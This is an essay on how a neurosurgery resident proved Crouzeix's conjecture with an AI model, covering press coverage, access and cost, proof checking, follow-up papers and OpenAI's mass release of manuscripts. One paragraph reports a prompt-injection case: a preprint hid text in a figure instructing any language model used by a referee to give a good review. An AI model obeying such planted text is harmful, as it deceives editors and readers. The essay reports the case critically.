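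The figure of "tens of thousands" of hypotheses in sixteen hours could be right. Producing 20,000 would mean a new one about every three seconds. If Jin's run had used 64 agents, the most that OpenAI's earlier prompt allowed, each agent would have needed a new hypothesis only about every three minutes. But unless someone defined what counts as a hypothesis and counted them in a log, "tens of thousands" is best read as "very many".

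The phrase "physical" disconnection from the internet (物理断网) began as a metaphor at NetEase, which explained directly after it that the prompt barred the model from the public internet and other outside material. Phoenix repeated the phrase without the explanation, so its readers could easily think the computer had been unplugged from the network. NetEase also made an error, writing that the restriction forced the model to reason from axioms and think in a purely original way, though the model still had everything it had learned in training.

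NetEase's opening scene also puts Townsend at the wrong university and Jin's paper on the wrong server. Phoenix correctly places Townsend at Cornell. Hachette Australia's author biography, *Alex Townsend*, confirms this and mentions a teaching prize he won there in 2022. The 2021 conference listing for *Crouzeix's Conjecture and Related Problems*, by Bickel, Greenbaum and colleagues, places Greenbaum at Washington.

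ITBear attributed the news to "an international mathematics journal", but no journal had published *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, and *SIAM News* is a newspaper. ITBear also said the three experts verified the proof jointly, although Weisstein describes their checks as independent. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the paper had passed formal refereeing, when in fact three well-qualified people had read it and found it correct.

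Some of what ITBear added has no visible source. It quotes Townsend as saying that AI had found a path that humans had never imagined, and that such simplicity completely overturned traditional mathematical taste. It doesn't say where or when he said this, and neither Phoenix nor Yicai Global has the quotation. The quotation is unreliable unless it can be found in Townsend's own writing. ITBear also describes scholars as split between admirers and doubters but names none of them. It ends with the idea that a clinician had used medical thinking to "train" a mathematical AI, but Jin only prompted an existing model.

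NetEase made the most misleading claim when it wrote that Jin's career had nothing whatever to do with mathematics, though this is less obviously wrong than the other errors. It overlooks his February preprint on the numerical range, which Phoenix, Yicai Global and ITBear don't mention either. The omission matters more than putting Townsend at the wrong university, because it would lead readers to think that a doctor had come across a famous problem and handed it to a chatbot, when he had been working on closely related questions for months.

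### The doctor, the model, the nation and the mathematics

Townsend and Greenbaum put the neurosurgery resident in their title, and most of the news reports followed them. Writers elsewhere chose very different openings.

| Account | What comes first | How Jin appears |
|---|---|---|
| NetEase | The doctor | An "intern" in the headline, correctly a resident in the text |
| Yicai Global | The doctor | By name, with his hospital and post |
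| Phoenix | A "Chinese doctor" in the headline, the 2025 affair in the text | By name, with details of his education |
| ITBear | A "Chinese doctor" | By name, as an unconventional mathematician |
| ter Denge | The University of Twente's own researcher | Unnamed, as "a Chinese neurosurgeon in training" |
| Quantum Calculus | The machine | Unnamed, as "the Chinese surgeon who prompted the AI" |
| Washington University in St. Louis | The mathematics, then the way the proof was found | By name and occupation, with no nationality |
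| Weisstein | The inequality | By surname, as the author of a proof |

Phoenix and ITBear both mention Jin's nationality and name the American model in their headlines, but neither presents the proof as a Chinese victory over anyone. Both articles end with a list of recent AI results, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, including a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that Anthropic announced on 11 August. Phoenix and ITBear seem to have found Jin and the American technology equally interesting.

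The most partisan headline appeared in the Dutch outlet U-Today, the University of Twente's news site, which ran Ter Denge's interview as *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem*. The introduction credits Schwenninger and Lorist with solving the conjecture and doesn't mention an earlier proof. Jin comes up only in the reply to the fifth of six questions, when Schwenninger volunteers that someone else had proved it about eight days earlier. A reader who stopped after the introduction would have thought the Dutch proof was the first. University papers normally lead with their own researchers, and Schwenninger was generous about other people's contributions, but "cracks" needed a qualification. The interview also dates the conjecture to 2007, the year of the 11.08 bound, instead of 2004.

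NetEase's report has the most mathematics of the news reports, though its tone is excitable and it opens by announcing that the world of mathematics has just exploded. It states the inequality and explains that non-normal matrices can behave in ways that are hard to predict. But it introduces matrices through quantum mechanics, Google's ranking of web pages and the training of language models, so a reader could expect a better constant to improve all three. When Ter Denge asked what the result was good for, Schwenninger answered that "the average person on the street won't notice much of it", which describes its practical value more accurately than anything in the Chinese reports.

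### Little sign of it in the American and British press

At least one report appeared in German. Knill mentions "the German article" in his post on Quantum Calculus but doesn't give its title or publisher, and he repeats only its point that people can still understand and verify the proof. English-language readers outside Asia had mainly the essay itself and blog posts about it. A few searches in English found no report on Jin by a major American or British news organisation. They suggest that the proof was not big news in the United States or Britain, but they are too few to rule out any reports there, and they don't show whether the press in France, Crouzeix's own country, covered it.

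The press was nonetheless interested in AI's role in mathematics. Fortune (2026) covered the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture on 21 July, as did Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when one can recover the input of a polynomial map from its output. Fortune described mathematicians as reduced to the role of shepherds.

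An even closer precedent was Liam Price, whom Scientific American covered in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics and used a ChatGPT Pro subscription to solve a problem of Erdős. The article opens with his name, his lack of training and his chatbot, much as Yicai Global's report on Jin does. Howlett linked to it in July, so the story of an amateur solving an old problem with ChatGPT was no longer new when Jin's proof became known. Crouzeix's conjecture is also much less famous than the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI had promoted the cycle double cover proof alongside a product launch, while Jin's proof was publicized only by an essay in a mathematical society's newspaper. Any of these could explain the lack of attention to Jin's proof, though editors might simply have missed it.

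The difference affected the quality of the reporting as well as the amount. Howlett asked Noga Alon and Andrew Sutherland, who had not written the cycle double cover proof, what they thought of it. Smithsonian Magazine repeated a caution from Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, who had told Mashable that a single counterexample was not nearly as big a deal as a proof of the Jacobian conjecture would have been. Phoenix and ITBear name no mathematician who assessed Jin's result, apart from the few who had checked the proof or found another. Nobody in their articles was in a position to ask whether Jin had been lucky in his choice of problem or how much he had already known about it.

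## Who can now do frontier mathematics with AI?

Some people think AI is making professional training in mathematics unnecessary, and they welcome this. Fortune reported on 21 July that Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had hailed the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture as the return of the "gentleman scientist". That result was poor evidence for this view, because Levent Alpöge, who found the counterexample, has a doctorate in mathematics. Jin's proof, posted six days later, supports it much better. Townsend and Greenbaum, whom Kottke quotes, more cautiously "suspect" that such cases will become "increasingly common".

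That does not mean that anyone can now prove a major theorem. An outsider has to pick a problem that a model can solve, set the model to work on it and pay for the run. Someone must then judge whether the proof is correct and persuade specialists to check it. Jin managed all of this, but he had more knowledge and help than the phrase "no specialised training" suggests.

### Choosing a problem

Jin had come to Crouzeix's conjecture through his own research, and he knew months before the run what a proof had to achieve.

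An outsider without that background can take a problem from a list. Liam Price, the amateur who solved an old problem with ChatGPT in April 2026, used the Erdős problems website, which collects open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American, Price and his occasional collaborator Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, began in late 2025 by giving a free version of ChatGPT problems picked at random from the site. The site states each problem precisely and records what people have already proved, which an outsider would find hard to work out alone. But the problems vary enormously in difficulty and importance, and many of the AI solutions were less original than they first seemed.

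Brett Wick would like mathematicians to choose problems for AI searches more deliberately. In his commentary for Washington University in St. Louis, he lists seven features that might make a problem suitable for a long AI search, all of which Crouzeix's conjecture had.

| Feature on Wick's list | In Crouzeix's conjecture |
|---|---|
| A sharp, unambiguous target | The constant 2, for every matrix and polynomial |
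| Many genuinely different formulations | Spectral sets, boundary integrals, dilations |
| Intermediate conjectures that are cheap to falsify | The hope that m₁ is never negative, which fails for some 3 by 3 matrices |
| Finite or computational models that expose bad ideas | Small matrices, on which a computer can test any proposed inequality |
| Existing theory that is almost sufficient | Crouzeix's tools of 2007, which needed one more lemma |
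| Identifiable bottleneck lemmas | The single term responsible for the excess of 0.414 over 2 |
| A plausible chance that one new observation removes most of the difficulty | Jin's sampling, or Lorist and Schwenninger's use of successive powers |

Wick wrote the list after the proof and with this conjecture in mind, so the perfect match is less impressive than it looks. Nobody could have confirmed the last feature in advance. To test whether the list predicts success, someone would have to score many open problems before running the searches, then see whether the high scorers are solved more often. Wick suggests a modest version, in which researchers run low-compute "reconnaissance searches" on several candidates before spending a lot of computing on one.

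He expects such searches to do badly on problems that need an entirely new theory, or where every finite example is misleading. Outsiders will struggle to recognise these problems, because it is hard to judge whether existing theory is almost sufficient without knowing it. Wick thinks most mathematicians learned to judge this over years of seeing which of their conjectures were settled quickly, and that they would have trouble writing down their criteria. Jin liked Crouzeix's conjecture because it was short and geometric, but plenty of short, attractive conjectures remain unsolved despite many attempts.

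### Townsend's attempts and Jin's run

Alex Townsend had chosen the same conjecture and knew far more about it, but NetEase reports that his several hundred attempts all failed. NetEase was retelling Townsend and Greenbaum's essay, so the story may well come from Townsend himself. But Wick, who also worked from the essay, doesn't mention it, and NetEase gets other details wrong in the same passage, so "several hundred" is best treated as a rough figure from a single source.

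If each attempt had had a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 independent attempts would all have failed only about 5 per cent of the time. The real chance was therefore probably below 1 per cent for the models and questions Townsend used. This estimate is rough because the attempts weren't fully independent. A model asked the same question again often makes the same mistake.

Jin's attempt differed from Townsend's in several ways. Jin had GPT-5.6 Sol from the start, whereas most of Townsend's year on the problem came before its release. NetEase describes Townsend as asking the model separate questions, while Jin ran many agents at once for sixteen hours. Some of the answers Townsend got had stalled at one crucial lemma, and Jin's prompt told the agents to abandon any route that ended at a lemma as hard as the conjecture.

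These things all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The newer model is the most likely candidate, because Lorist and Schwenninger needed only two days of ordinary sessions with a version of it.

Directing the search is now probably the easiest part for another outsider. Jin's prompt is public, and adapting it to a new problem mainly means replacing the definitions, the statement and the list of likely errors, which a model can help with.

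### What did the run cost?

Neither Jin's paper nor Wick's commentary gives the cost of the run or names the subscription it needed. ChatGPT subscribers normally pay a flat monthly fee for use up to certain limits, so the sixteen-hour run may have cost Jin no more than a one-hour run. ChatGPT Pro, the plan that Price used, cost $200 a month when OpenAI introduced it in December 2024. Many researchers in rich countries could afford that for a month or two, but it is a lot for a student. An AI researcher gave Price and Barreto their subscriptions to encourage them.

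The fee also differs from the cost of the computing. If Jin's run had used 64 agents (the limit in OpenAI's earlier prompt) throughout, it would have taken about a thousand agent-hours, and under a flat fee OpenAI would have paid for most of them. Amateurs who rely on such a plan depend on a company's pricing, which can change at any time.

Wick worries more about institutions than about individuals. Pure mathematics has needed little expensive equipment, so in principle a mathematician at a modest university could work on the same theorem as one at an elite university. He fears this will end if results come to depend on the best models, many parallel agents and runs lasting days. A well-funded group could search for weeks across all its best problems, while a student might have only a few hours with a conversational model. Wick compares this gap to the one between researchers with supercomputer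 time and those without it.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each run on a certain kind of problem has a 2 per cent chance of producing a theorem. A student who can afford one run has only that chance, while a group that can afford a hundred independent runs has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, even if its members are no cleverer. The advantage would shrink if success were very likely or if repeated runs failed in the same way, but for problems at the edge of what a model can do, spending more money would directly improve the chance of a result.

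Many American mathematics departments are badly placed to compete. Fortune reports that federal funding for mathematics research has fallen by roughly 72 per cent under the Trump administration's cuts to the National Science Foundation. Doctoral admissions at top research universities are down 15 per cent, and George Washington University will admit no funded doctoral students in mathematics. Fortune says the funding cuts began before AI threatened mathematicians' work, so AI did not cause them, but they leave departments with less money for AI. Fortune also explains "gentleman scientist" as a term for rich savants like Benjamin Franklin, who are an odd model for opening mathematics to everyone.

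Wick would address access to AI before refereeing or disclosure rules, because people who can run long searches now will produce the results that others referee later. He wants departments to give access first to graduate students and junior faculty, who have the least power to negotiate for it. Jin's case is somewhat reassuring, since he used a publicly available model and no report mentions a grant for the run. But it can't show how long the best publicly available model will be good enough to compete.

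Cheaper models would ease the problem if they can do the same work. *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* cites two September preprints by OpenAI on the complete version of the conjecture. These come closest to a repetition of Jin's work by later AI, and they prove more than Jin did. They are not a clean test, because both proofs of the original conjecture had been public for weeks by then, and OpenAI's own work shows little about what an ordinary subscriber could achieve.

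The best way to test how much luck contributed to Jin's success would be to run GPT-5.6 Sol offline twenty times with Jin's published prompt. A newer model may have seen the proof in training, and any model with web access could look it up. If half the runs produced a proof, then luck played little part. If all twenty failed, the true success rate would probably be below about 14 per cent. The same test on cheaper models of the same age would show how much Jin's success depended on using the strongest one.

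### Recognising a proof and getting it checked

Jin was better prepared to recognise a proof than his basic university courses suggest, because in February he had proved an identity that the July argument also uses. The argument begins with the positive weights along the edge of a region. Each weight is the Hermitian part of n(σI − A)⁻¹, where σ is a point on the edge and n is the outward direction there, written as a complex number of modulus 1. The identity shows that multiplying the weight by σI − A on the right and by the conjugate transpose of σI − A on the left removes the inverse. One can then tell from the position of W(A) that the result is positive.

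The identity is elementary, and AI may have helped with the February paper too. Still, anyone who had worked through that paper would have recognised the opening of the July proof. The sampling that followed was new to everyone, but Jin could rely on Lean to check it.

Price had much less to go on. His problem, number 1196 on the Erdős site, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no member divides another. The primes are an example. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up

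1 / (n log n)

over its members n. The primes score about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores more. Erdős also guessed that if one allows only large numbers, the highest possible score falls towards exactly 1. The limit can't be lower. For any k, the numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats, form a primitive set whose smallest member is 2ᵏ, and as k grows their scores approach 1. The hard part was to show that nothing does better in the limit, and Lichtman had tried and got stuck.

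Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon. He told Scientific American that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution". He sent it to Barreto, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao then wrote a shorter proof that brings out the main idea, and they already see other uses for the method.

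Price's contribution was to pose the question and pass the answer to Barreto, who understood it better. Without Barreto, a correct proof might have stayed in Price's chat history, or Price might have posted it in a form that no specialist had the patience to read. Jin did considerably more, turning his model's argument into a paper that specialists could check.

An expert, Tao, also followed up Lech Mazur's AI-assisted proof of Sendov's conjecture in August 2026. His Lean version, listed in Reservoir, covers both Sendov's conjecture and a sharper one by Phelps and Rodriguez. Sendov conjectured that if a polynomial of degree at least 2 has all its zeros in the closed unit disk, each zero is within distance 1 of a point where the derivative vanishes. For zⁿ − 1, the derivative vanishes only at 0, which is exactly 1 away from every zero. Phelps and Rodriguez conjectured that every zero has such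 a point strictly closer than 1 unless the polynomial has essentially this form.

Tao was an obvious person to do this, because in 2020 he had proved Sendov's conjecture for all polynomials of sufficiently high degree. The Lean version settles whether the theorem is true, but not how much mathematics Mazur knew or how much of the idea came from a model, so his case is weaker evidence about outsiders than Price's. Still, a leading specialist gave his time to a proof that others had started, as Lichtman and Tao had done for Price.

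Checking proofs was already a weak point with earlier models. *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs* (Verbeken, 2026) describes how Verbeken and four colleagues developed a proof about the eigenvalues of matrices with ChatGPT-5.2, including where the model materially helped and where verification remained a bottleneck. An amateur could have used the same consumer product, but would have had to verify the proof without four colleagues.

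Another outsider would therefore need to know enough mathematics to spot a false proof, or have a friend who does, and would then need a specialist willing to read the result. Jin was lucky to have both. The experts on Crouzeix's conjecture were a small group who knew what they were looking for, and one of them had apparently been trying to get the same proof out of ChatGPT for a year. It could take much longer to find a reader for a correct proof in an area that nobody was following.

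### How many runs failed?

Jin's success can't show how likely such a run is to succeed, because people publish successes and rarely mention failures. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each gave a model a well-known open problem and had a 1 in 200 chance of solving it. About five would succeed and be reported in the press, and the other 995 would have nothing to announce. If only ten had tried, each with an even chance, the press would also report about five successes, although each person's chance would have been 100 times higher.

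Jin's record has the same gap. Neither Wick nor Weisstein reports whether the sixteen-hour run was his first attempt at the conjecture, or whether he had tried the prompt on other problems. Price said he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes", which implies that he had tried others, but the article doesn't give a number. It is unusual that we know about Townsend's several hundred failures, and we probably wouldn't if the conjecture had stayed open.

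A company that tries a long list of problems can report something closer to a success rate. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, roughly 9 per cent. Because this figure includes partial progress and Jin didn't have that model, it is only a rough guide to what an amateur can expect. It does suggest that most attempts on open problems still fail, but that someone who tries enough of them will succeed fairly often.

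Selection also affects which problems people hear about. A model may solve many questions that nobody cares about and fail at most of the famous ones, but an outsider's proof becomes news only if the problem has a name and a history. Some failed runs end in a convincing but wrong proof instead of an admission of failure. These proofs waste a reader's time and are then forgotten, so a proper count would have to include them.

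Wick's proposed experiments with different versions of the search would help, especially if the researchers published the list of problems in advance, as medical researchers register trials, and then reported every run. Otherwise each department could announce only the searches that worked, which would introduce the same bias. The experiments would cost little compared with most experimental science, and their results would be much more useful than another report of a success.

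### Does expertise still matter?

The best argument for expertise starts with how much of it went into these successes. Specialists had spent more than two decades building the theory that both proofs of Crouzeix's conjecture use. Schwenninger told ter Denge that "you never solve a problem like this on your own", and his own case supports him. He and Lorist did not need a sixteen-hour run or 64 agents, because they knew which estimates had failed and could see at once that an observation by the model was the missing one. Townsend recognised that several hundred answers were wrong, but someone who knew less might have posted one of them as a breakthrough. It took Barreto to notice Price's proof and Lichtman to make sense of it.

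But none of this expertise had produced the proof. Townsend could tell that his answers were wrong but couldn't correct them, and a doctor succeeded within weeks of GPT-5.6's release. In Price's case, knowledge may even have been a handicap. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and that "there was some kind of mental block". The model used a formula that was well known in neighbouring fields but nobody had thought to apply to this problem.

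Much of what an outsider lacks is now available from a model, a public prompt or Lean. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single AI result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough", though some were good enough for professional journals. It also described cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human involvement. By the end of July, AI had settled the cycle double cover conjecture and Crouzeix's. Price needed an expert to decipher his model's proof in April, but three months later Jin's argument reached specialists in readable form, with a formal proof.

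The second argument is more convincing about finding proofs. The value of knowing the field is falling quickly for well-posed problems with plenty of existing theory, and there is little reason to expect that to stop. Expertise keeps more of its value in deciding whether a problem is worth solving or whether a formal statement means what it should. An outsider can rely on others for those judgements, as Price did, but only while there are experts to make them.

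The sensible course for outsiders is close to what Jin did. They should learn enough about one problem to recognise an old argument, publish the prompt and a Lean proof, make the new step easy to find, and expect most runs to fail. An amateur who gives a model one famous conjecture after another may eventually get lucky, but is more likely to collect convincing but wrong proofs, and specialists will soon stop reading messages from someone who sends those.

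Students face a harder choice. Wick suggests that advisers go through his checklist with them, ideally before they commit to a dissertation topic, and ask whether the problem looks "search-shaped". A problem with all seven features is a good one to attack with AI, but a stranger with the same model might solve it when the student is halfway through a doctorate. Advisers have often started students on questions that look manageable, and those may be solved first. A student could use AI to finish such a problem quickly and use the time saved to work out what the solution means, but only with access to a strong model and an adviser who rewards that kind of work.

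Specialists have the most to gain in the short run, because they can use the same models as outsiders and need less luck. Lorist and Schwenninger had a new proof within days of their first sessions. But on famous problems in their field, specialists now compete with anyone who has a suitable subscription and some patience, and with AI companies, which can run far more searches than any individual.

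## Can the profession check and absorb results that come this fast?

Townsend and Greenbaum predicted that outsiders would make more of the discoveries while experts still did most of the checking. That division of work succeeded for Jin's proof, which three specialists read within about two weeks. They knew the problem well and had good reason to put other work aside for it, but they could not do the same for a hundred papers a month.

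In his commentary for Washington University in St. Louis, Brett Wick writes that a person might seriously pursue a handful of approaches to a problem over several years, whereas an AI system can try many more, discard failures with little effort and carry on for hours without tiring. The checking of proofs has not sped up to match. Journals rely on other mathematicians to referee submitted papers, usually unpaid and in whatever time teaching leaves them. If referees can just keep up today, and submissions rise tenfold while the number of referees stays the same, the queue will grow by nine papers for every one they finish.

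Junior researchers would suffer first from refereeing delays. A tenured professor can wait three years for a report, but someone on a two-year contract needs accepted papers before applying for the next job.

Referees could hand some of the reading to AI, but authors have already tried to exploit that. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published research, found an instruction hidden in a figure of a preprint, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. It asked any language model a referee might use for a "balanced but ultimately good review". The paper later appeared in a biomechanics journal, and the publisher has since retracted it. Hidden text has no effect on Lean, so formal proofs are a safer way to save referees' time, at least for checking the steps.

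### The papers that followed

The months after Jin's proof are a small test of how well a field can absorb such a result. Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin (2026), in *Sharp spectral constants for scaled q-numerical ranges*, settled the conjecture that O'Loughlin and Rani had made in March. In place of the single unit vector x, the q-numerical range uses two unit vectors x and y with y*x = q, and consists of the numbers y*Ax. Dividing these by q gives a region that contains W(A) and grows as |q| falls from 1 towards 0. A larger region needs a smaller constant, and the best one turns out to be

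2|q| / (1 + √(1 − |q|²)),

or 1 if this is less than 1. For |q| = 1 it is Crouzeix's 2, for |q| = 0.9 it is about 1.25, and from |q| = 0.8 downwards the region needs no extra factor at all.

Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin's proof changes coordinates, replacing A by S⁻¹AS for an invertible matrix S. The condition number ‖S‖‖S⁻¹‖ measures how much S distorts lengths. They show that the numerical ranges of S⁻¹AS, for every S with condition number at most γ, together make up exactly the scaled region, where q = 2/(γ + 1/γ). They also show that if the best constant K for A on this region is above 1, then for some such S the best constant for S⁻¹AS on the same region is γK. Since the region contains the numerical range of S⁻¹AS, Crouzeix's theorem implies that γK is at most 2, so K is at most 2/γ. For q = 0.8, γ is 2, so K can't exceed 1.

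As they were finishing, Jin added the same inequality to his own preprint. The conjecture had stood for five months before two proofs appeared at almost the same time. The second proof is still useful because the coordinate change also works for other kinds of region.

On 1 September, five weeks after Jin's first version, *On the abstract approach to spectral constants*, by Badea, O'Loughlin and Virtanen, proved the conjecture of Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford in a few pages. The conjecture replaces the matrix and its polynomials by an abstract rule θ that turns functions into matrices and respects multiplication, and replaces the companion by an abstract map α. If the average of θ(f) and θ(α(f))* never has a norm above the maximum of |f|, and α maps the constant 1 to itself, then the norm of θ(f) should be at most twice that maximum. The paper combines ingredients from both earlier proofs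 by applying Lorist and Schwenninger's lemma to the functions (1 + wf)/(1 − wf), the family that Jin had used. It also drops two of the original assumptions, so the result holds in infinite dimensions and for companions of any bounded size.

The complete version, in which the polynomial has matrix coefficients, was harder. Crouzeix had proposed it in 2007 and proved it then with the constant 11.08. Åhag and colleagues reached the constant 2 for matrices of size up to 3 by 3. They began with a column of ordinary functions f₁, …, fₖ for which |f₁|² + … + |fₖ|² is at most 1 on W(A), and showed that

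f₁(A)*f₁(A) + … + fₖ(A)*fₖ(A) ≤ 4I,

with a matching bound for rows. They then proved that if the complete inequality fails for some n by n matrix, it already fails for a polynomial whose coefficients have r rows and s columns, where r and s are both at least 2 and r + s is at most n. Since 2 + 2 is more than 3, no 3 by 3 matrix can be a counterexample.

The same paper shows that the complete form of Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford's conjecture is false for general algebras. In the counterexample the norm is at least 2.002, above the conjectured 2.

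Sam Looi of the California Institute of Technology had also proved the 3 by 3 case in early August and circulated the manuscript to colleagues that month. Looi's *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* appeared on 31 October. Its introduction mentions that proofs for matrices of every size were already available in two preprints by OpenAI.

The first of these, dated 23 September, has "optimal similarity" in its subtitle. A similarity is a change of coordinates, and Vern Paulsen showed in 1984 that a complete bound of 2 is equivalent to the existence of a similarity, with condition number at most 2, after which the constant 1 is enough. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has the disc of radius 1/2 as its numerical range. Halving the second coordinate vector turns it into the matrix with rows (0, 1/2) and (0, 0), which has norm 1/2, so the constant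 1 is enough for that disc by a classical theorem of von Neumann. The complete version guarantees such a change of coordinates for every matrix. The second preprint, dated 26 September, is called *A direct proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality*.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Work | Declared use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Best constants for scaled q-numerical ranges | Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin | No statement |
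| August, later revised | Complete version up to 3 by 3 | Åhag and colleagues | Not mentioned in the acknowledgements |
| 1 September | Clouâtre–Ostermann–Ransford conjecture | *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* | No statement |
| 23 and 26 September | Complete version for every size | Two OpenAI preprints | OpenAI is the only listed author |
| 24 September | Smaller constants for regions with holes | Crouzeix and Greenbaum | Greenbaum used ChatGPT 5.6 Pro "in many aspects" |
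| 31 October | Shorter proof up to 3 by 3 | *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* | No statement |

Only one of the five papers with human authors discloses any use of AI. The other four groups may have used none, or may have used it and seen no need to say so. Readers can't tell which, so it's hard to know how much of the autumn's progress depended on models.

The field coped well with the pace. Crouzeix and Greenbaum generalized Lorist and Schwenninger's lemma so that they could cut any number of discs out of the numerical range, each adding at most 2 to the constant. Looi proved another variant for columns of functions, and Åhag and colleagues reworked Jin's sampling to handle several functions at once. People who adapt an argument have to go through it step by step, and a serious mistake would probably have stopped them. Both original proofs have therefore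 had closer scrutiny than most papers get from a journal.

Formal refereeing will be more awkward. O'Loughlin and Virtanen each have two papers in the table, so some of the best-qualified referees are writing competing or closely related work. The paper by Åhag and colleagues has thirteen sections. Near the end, they check the signs of polynomials of degree up to 28 in exact arithmetic to confirm that one region lies inside another, and few referees would repeat that without a computer.

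### The variant that AI could not solve

Schwenninger told ter Denge on 25 August that AI could not yet solve the remaining variant of the conjecture, but he didn't say which variant he meant. The likely candidates are the complete version and the conjecture of Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford, since Jin had already proved the inequality for scaled q-numerical ranges.

He almost certainly meant the complete version. Crouzeix had proposed it, and it directly strengthens his own inequality. Lorist and Schwenninger had just written that their method did not prove it. A week after the interview, *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* still listed it as open.

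In that case his forecast held for 29 days, until the date on OpenAI's first preprint. Looi cites a specific theorem from each of the two preprints as a proof of the variant in all dimensions, so both cover it in full. If Schwenninger meant the abstract conjecture, three mathematicians proved it within a week and declared no help from AI, so the forecast would not have failed in the same way.

Schwenninger had good mathematical reasons for caution. His own lemma does not carry over to the complete version, and the specialists who published on the problem that summer got no further than 3-by-3 matrices. But knowing the obstacle better than almost anyone did not help him judge how long a model would take to overcome it. Journals and funding bodies planning for the next few years can expect to predict such progress no better than he did.

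### 722 manuscripts in a day

The two preprints on the complete version were very probably part of a much larger release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in a public repository on 6 October. One manuscript has 18 September in its file name, the same style of date that Looi gives for the Crouzeix preprints. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

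OpenAI estimates that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). That is roughly 1,100 hours for 372 results, presumably not counting problems on which the model made no progress. If a specialist needed a full working week to understand and check each result, all 372 would take about 15,000 hours, or more than eight years for one person. Some results will need only an afternoon and others several months, but checking them clearly takes far more human time than writing them did.

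Lean makes a result easier to check when there is a formal proof, but OpenAI had formalised only some of the results. The company warned in its guide to the repository that the others might contain errors, Chen notes.

The first errors emerged within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign that invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from it. Retraction Watch reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Townsend was not surprised that one error had led to the withdrawal of three papers, and he suspected that people would find more errors.

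The 17 withdrawn or revised papers are 2.4 per cent of the total. This is low, but it counts only the problems found in the first day, when nobody could have read more than a fraction of the material. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many papers specialists had read closely. A better test would be to pay specialists to check fifty of the papers without Lean code, chosen at random.

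Most of the mathematicians who built on the Crouzeix proofs reworked the argument they borrowed, and so checked it. But OpenAI's two later papers reused a faulty construction from the first. When one model produces a chain of results in a few weeks, nobody independent works through the first result before the second appears. A long chain without Lean code therefore deserves more suspicion than the same number of unconnected papers.

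The release is still important. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a report by Siobhan Roberts of The New York Times, opens with the mathematician Alex Kontorovich saying, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. The results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function. Roberts found mathematicians divided between excitement and alarm, and experts expected the upheaval to affect graduate students most.

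### Who should do the checking?

Organised opposition started before the October release. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its foundation on 12 September, aiming to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". It set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. Anyone in the research community, from graduate students upwards, can join for free.

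Members of the Association for Human Mathematics make two public commitments, according to its *Members* page. They won't give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and they won't publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including referee reports. A third commitment, not to use AI models in research at all, is optional.

On 21 October the Association had 1,008 members, of whom 654 had made the third commitment, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). Two days later the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技) wrongly reported, in an article on Phoenix, that all of them were giving up AI in their research. About a third had kept open the option of using it, roughly the same proportion as when the Association's page listed 808 members. The members object mainly to the companies, and many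 evidently still find the tools useful or don't want to rule them out.

The Association responded to the release the next day in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It first objects that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". The Association sees the posting of so many manuscripts at once as a show of power rather than scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao posted the statement on his blog as a guest post and noted that he had used AI to convert the file.

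The statement also accuses OpenAI of ignoring the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose first advice was that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. Martin Hairer, a professor at EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, is one of the group's nine members. Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to an open statement by mathematicians, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He stresses that the members are independent of the company and receive no money, and admits that they "may end up doing a terrible job" of representing their colleagues.

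The accusation is fair about the release, but some of the work came earlier. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated three days before the group became public on 21 September. The two Crouzeix preprints are dated two and five days after the announcement.

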